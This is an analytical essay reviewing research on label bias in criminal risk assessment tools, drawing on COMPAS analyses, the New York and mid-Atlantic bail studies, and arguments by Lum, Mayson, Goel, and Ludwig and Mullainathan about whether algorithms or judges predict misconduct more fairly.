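People who build prediction models often assume that an extra input can't hurt, because a model can ignore anything uninformative. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can fail when the label is biased. Write $Y$ for offending, $Y'$ for arrest, $X$ for the inputs a model already has and $Z$ for the extra one. Suppose the model's prediction changes in a straight line with $Z$. Then leaving $Z$ out gives predictions of offending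 that are at least as accurate, and usually more so, if

$$\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)=-\operatorname{sign}\operatorname{Cov}(Y',Z\mid X)$$

In words, among people with the same other inputs, those with more of $Z$ get arrested more but offend less, or the reverse. If arrests differed from offending only by random error unrelated to the inputs, adding information would be safe.

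The main example is neighbourhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily, and that where people live has little effect on how they behave. The person in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, and so will probably commit fewer in future. But past conduct is only a rough guide to future conduct, while the patrols continue, so this person is still more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly raise this person's predicted chance of arrest, but the change is in the wrong direction if the prediction is used to estimate offending.

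Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, covering arrests from 2013 to 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also knew whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but nobody had data on actual reoffending, so the authors simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending of

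$$\Pr(B=1)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\left(-1-\tfrac{1}{100}\,\text{age}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{past arrests}+\rho Z\right)$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the assumed link between district and offending. They then varied $\rho$. When it was negative, the model without location predicted the simulated offending better. When it was sufficiently positive, the model with location did.

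The condition is hard to apply in practice because the test can't determine which value of $\rho$ is true of that county. Builders can check in their data whether an input is associated with more arrests, but they have to assume how it relates to offending. The paper's medical example is firmer because the data include a direct measure of what the model is really for. A model trained to predict patients' future spending identified more people with at least three chronic diseases when its inputs left out past spending and demographic details.

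Race could meet the same condition as neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel remedy feature bias by adding race to the inputs, but if the label is rearrest, adding race could make the predictions of offending worse.

### A causal estimate from the COMPAS data

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tried to measure racial bias in ProPublica's COMPAS data with methods for estimating cause and effect. They report five estimates, in which black people's risk scores were 12.42% to 19.01% higher than those of otherwise similar people of all other races. One estimate weights people so that the two groups have similar characteristics. Three match black people with similar people from the other group and drop those without a good match. The last uses a causal forest, a large set of decision trees that sort people into small groups of similar people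 and compare scores within them.

These methods need enough comparable people in both groups. They also isolate the effect of race only if the groups, once matched on the recorded characteristics, don't differ in anything else that affects the score. That assumption is hard to accept here. According to the article, the analysis controls for criminal history, but the variables in the appendix include age, sex, marital status and whether the person was in jail, and neither a count of past arrests nor the current charge. Johndrow and Lum found that prior offences varied strongly with race in data from the same county, so much of the gap may come from longer criminal records. Those records may reflect biased policing, but this estimate can't separate policing from conduct.

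At one point the article describes the range as a gap in recidivism rates, but its appendix gives the outcome as COMPAS's own score from 1 to 10. The estimate therefore doesn't compare arrests with offences, or even use arrests as its outcome. To argue that biased arrests cause the gap in the COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite another study, which found a racial gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. They concede that the similarity is not conclusive proof, but call it a strong indication. This seems to overstate the evidence, since gaps in two different quantities can easily be similar in size by chance.

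Their second finding is that common models enlarge the disparity. In the data, black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. When they trained a logistic regression on those scores, the figure rose to 2.66 in its predictions. They attribute the increase to training the model to predict a biased outcome accurately. But a model that rates people only "high" or "low" can exaggerate a difference between groups even when its labels are accurate, because it gives everyone with the same characteristics the more common rating among them. The increase is a good reason to be wary of two-category ratings, but it isn't evidence about arrests.

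Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use these results to argue that making a model rate black people and others as high-risk equally often need not reduce public safety, provided the correction is no larger than the racial bias in arrests. That reasoning is sound, but applying it requires an estimate of the bias. Several of the figures they cite concern drug arrests. For violence, they cite research that finds no racial difference in offending after controlling for poverty and neighbourhood. Those controls help to explain why people offend, but arrest records can be accurate even if poverty accounts for the whole difference in offending between two groups. The victim surveys suggest that the racial bias in arrests for violence is small on average, so a correction large enough for marijuana arrests would probably be too large for a score meant to predict robbery.

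## Replies from defenders of risk assessment, and the reception

Few defenders of risk assessment tools deny that arrest records can misstate offending. Goel, Shroff and colleagues (2021), in *The accuracy, equity, and jurisprudence of criminal risk assessment*, count label bias (error in the outcome label that differs systematically between groups) among the most serious problems with the tools. They disagree with critics about the remedy, arguing that developers can often correct biased inputs and could predict outcomes that the records capture better, such as arrests for violent crimes. They also insist on comparing the tools with unaided judges, who have to estimate risk anyway and often do so by instinct.

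### Better inputs and better labels

Both repairs are difficult in practice. Correcting a biased input usually requires giving the model each defendant's race. Mayson's 2019 law article *Bias In, Bias Out* reports a nearly universal belief that tools must not use race at all. Developers who find that an input predicts differently for black and white defendants therefore usually drop it. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission dropped past arrests and used past convictions instead, although this made the model less accurate.

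Predicting violent arrests has better support, since the victim surveys suggest that police don't, on average, arrest black people more readily for violence. But violent arrests are rare, which makes them hard to predict. In 2018 the Pennsylvania commission concluded that it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. A court that followed the advice of Goel and colleagues could therefore get a less biased label but no usable score. Mayson praises the commission's conclusion. She thinks builders who can't predict the event that matters should stop there, rather than go back to predicting arrests of any kind because those are more common. She adds that somebody has to decide whether burglary, a bar fight or drunk driving counts as violent, and that the records would still be skewed if white communities reported domestic violence less often.

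### Blaming the builders

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two economists from the New York team, offer a broader defence in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. They argue that the fault lies with the people who built the tools, not with machine learning itself. They concede that the tools have a poor record. Some predict no better than judges, and others have had no effect on what courts do. In Kentucky, defendants with the same score on the Public Safety Assessment had different outcomes depending on their race, sometimes favouring white defendants and sometimes black defendants.

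They attribute racial bias to builders aiming for accuracy alone, although the public also cares about fairness. They call this omitted payoff bias, which arises when a tool predicts one outcome but the decision depends on several. For example, a builder who ignores fairness may train a model on arrests for minor offences, where officers have the most discretion. Such a tool can reach the courts because the agencies that buy it can't judge its quality and no regulator requires the kind of trials that a new medicine must go through.

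Ludwig and Mullainathan recommend that developers predict serious offences or convictions, and let models use race. They imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A model given each defendant's race can learn to discount the minority residents' arrests. This works if the model predicts missed court dates, but less well if it predicts rearrest, which they also mention, because the police will presumably keep making false arrests.

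Their best evidence comes from a tool they helped to build. The University of Chicago Crime Lab and its partners designed it to replace one that New York City had used since 2003, and it went into service in November 2019. The old tool recommended release for 32% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants. The new one recommends release for 83.9% of black defendants and 83.5% of white defendants, and it is calibrated by race. City officials chose the cut-offs by estimating how far releases could rise without more missed court dates. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt had predicted that risk tools would unquestionably worsen the racial imbalance in prisons, and these figures are evidence against such a broad claim. They don't address Lum's objection to rearrest, because the cut-offs weren't based on it. The gap may also have narrowed partly because the new tool recommends release for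 so many more people.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also argue that bias is easier to find and fix in a tool than in a person, since an auditor can inspect how the tool works. That is true of poor calibration or unequal error rates. But an ordinary audit will miss label bias, which Goel and colleagues rank among the most serious problems. As the invented example of groups A and B showed, an auditor can't detect it from arrest records alone.

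### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson agrees with Lum about arrests but thinks most critics misplace the blame. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to black people in the past, any competent forecast will rate it as more likely for them in the future, whether a model or a judge makes it. Judges also tend to rely on the same facts as the tools, above all the criminal record. She argues that abandoning the tools would leave the inequality in place and make it harder to see.

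Mayson argues that the right response depends on why the records differ by race. If people in the two groups really commit the offence at different rates, no adjustment can remove the difference without making the tool less informative. The court should then change how it uses the score and, where it can, offer high-risk people support instead of locking them up. If the difference comes from policing, the tool should stop predicting that event.

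This second answer conflicts with Johndrow and Lum's adjustment, which gives every race the same distribution of scores because nobody knows how much of the recorded difference is real. Mayson argues that this uncertainty is a reason not to adjust the scores, since nobody can cancel out a distortion of unknown size and the result would match neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. Her position is the more consistent of the two if a court can do without a prediction. A bail judge who is legally required to consider risk can't, and would have to rely on a private estimate instead.

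Mayson also warns that parity could hurt the people it is meant to protect. She cites a study of juveniles by Richard Berk, in which a model that had to rate the same share of each race as high-risk missed 50% of the black juveniles who had a new arrest and 40% of the white ones. Most crime is between people of the same race, so black communities would suffer more from the crimes the model failed to predict. But Berk counted arrests, so if police arrest black juveniles more readily for the same conduct, some of those extra misses are arrests that a white juvenile would have escaped.

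Judges do not have to share the tools' error. A judge in New Orleans could have known, as Mayson did, how little past arrests meant on a black man's record there, but a tool that simply counts arrests could not take this into account. Only evidence can show whether judges avoid the error in practice.

### A biased tool against a biased judge

A tool that inherits bias, by whatever route, can still do less harm than the judge it advises. But comparing the two requires an outcome label, and the label may favour the tool.

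In the earlier example, two invented groups each have 1,000 people and 300 reoffenders, but group A has more arrests. If the tool jails everyone in A and releases everyone in B, the records show 120 new arrests. If a judge instead jails 500 people from each group at random, they show 150, with 90 in A and 60 in B. Both approaches jail 1,000 people and leave 300 who reoffend, so jailing all of group A prevents no additional crime, but the arrest records make it look as if the tool has cut crime by a fifth. The New York team's main comparison avoids this problem because the team counted missed court dates.

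Evidence that judges disagree with one another does not depend on outcome data. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to 2025, decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so about 55% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be justified. When the team read the files for a sample of decisions that no simple rule could explain, every one involved a recording error, a charge from outside the county or some detail missing from the database. A risk assessment tool could make decisions more consistent but still be systematically too harsh on one group.

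Researchers usually need data on outcomes such as rearrest to show that judges are racially biased. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of defendants close to the line between release and detention. If judges applied one standard, black and white defendants at the line would have similar rearrest rates. The black defendants had a lower rate, which suggests that judges had held them to a stricter standard. The label bias Lum describes would strengthen this result. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the black defendants reoffended even less than the records indicate. The correction might go the other way for robbery and assault, because police in many places arrest a smaller share of black offenders than of white offenders.

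### Judges who override a tool

Courts don't let a tool decide alone, so the practical comparison is between a tool and a judge who has seen its advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on new-arrest risk. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

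A judge might override the tool simply because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. To separate that preference from skill at prediction, the team compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of judge $j$'s released defendants who missed court or were arrested again before their case ended. $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so if the tool had released the same number of people, starting with those it scored lowest. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge's overrides made predictions worse.

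The second quantity includes people whom the judges jailed, so the team had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. As in New York, cases reached the judges almost at random within a given shift and period. For all defendants below a given risk score, the team plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share that the judge released. It then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, to estimate how much misconduct would follow if everyone below that score were released. The team repeated this at other scores to get a figure for the tool at every judge's release rate.

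On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% (with a standard error of 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%. The team estimated that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, so the defendants they detained were, if anything, lower-risk than those they released.

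The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement and more likely to set conditions such as counselling or treatment for addiction. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for serious violence while on release.

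Label bias could affect these results, because most of the recorded misconduct was new arrests. A judge who sensibly discounted arrests in heavily policed districts would release people whom police then arrested again, and would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, to check whether judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. They found similar results each time. Police don't decide who misses court, so the finding that most judges do worse than the tool seems to hold despite the concern about label bias.

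Their findings on race are less certain. For about a third of the judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was smaller than the tool's, and more accurate judges were generally fairer. Both findings rely on recorded misconduct to identify comparable defendants. If police arrest non-white people more readily, the comparison may pair a non-white defendant with a white one who is more likely to offend.

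The economist Ashesh Rambachan made a more cautious estimate for New York City. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This is a minimum, so it doesn't imply that the rest predict well. If misconduct means missing court, Lum's objection to arrest records hardly affects the estimate. If it includes rearrest, some of the judges who appear mistaken may be correcting for police practice.

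### Effects in court

Better predictions change little if judges disregard them. *Man and machine* reviews research published mainly between 2010 and 2025 and concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Its searches were targeted rather than exhaustive, but its conclusion is consistent with the frequent overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. The tools in use are also less sophisticated than the debate suggests. Most rely on older statistical methods, and the review identifies only one real use of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. However, Lum's objection to biased labels applies equally to a simple regression fitted to rearrests.

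Modest effects limit both the bias a tool can spread and the bias it can remove, but these effects are averages. Angelova and colleagues report that in the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. An inflated arrest record could therefore matter a great deal to a defendant near that score.

Judges can also add a racial gap when they respond to a score. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that New York's judges received almost equal release recommendations for black and white defendants but still produced a three-point gap in favour of white defendants. According to research by Megan Stevenson that Mayson cites, judges in Kentucky's rural, mostly white counties responded to the scores differently from urban judges, so the reform disproportionately benefited white defendants.

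### The commentary and the wider argument

The influence of Lum's commentary is harder to trace than that of its argument. One confirmed citation is in a footnote to Mayson's article, where it supports the single point that the same score for rearrest can mean a different risk of crime for a black defendant than for a white one. Mayson defends risk assessment where the data are sound, and she doesn't use the commentary as a case against it. Her title repeats the phrase that Pacific Standard quoted from Lum, but she credits the title to Maron Deering, who came up with it in 2016, the year before the commentary appeared.

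In the wider debate, more than 100 civil rights organisations declared in August 2018 that courts should not use risk tools in pretrial decisions. Campaigners in Pennsylvania stalled a sentencing tool, arguing that it was racist because it was rooted in the racial disparities of the state's justice system. In a 2018 Pew survey that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite, 58% of American adults thought that algorithms would always be biased, and 56% found it unacceptable to use them in decisions such as parole. Lum's commentary deserves little of the credit for this, since ProPublica had brought the issue to a wide public a year earlier.

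Bao, Lum and colleagues applied the argument to research on algorithmic fairness. Researchers often test methods for making models fairer on ProPublica's COMPAS data, and treat rearrest as the outcome a good prediction should match. Bao and colleagues warn against using such data as a benchmark, because the records contain so many measurement errors that a better result on them does not mean fairer treatment in court. The warning applies to some of Lum's earlier work, since Johndrow and Lum had tested their adjustment on the same Broward County arrests.
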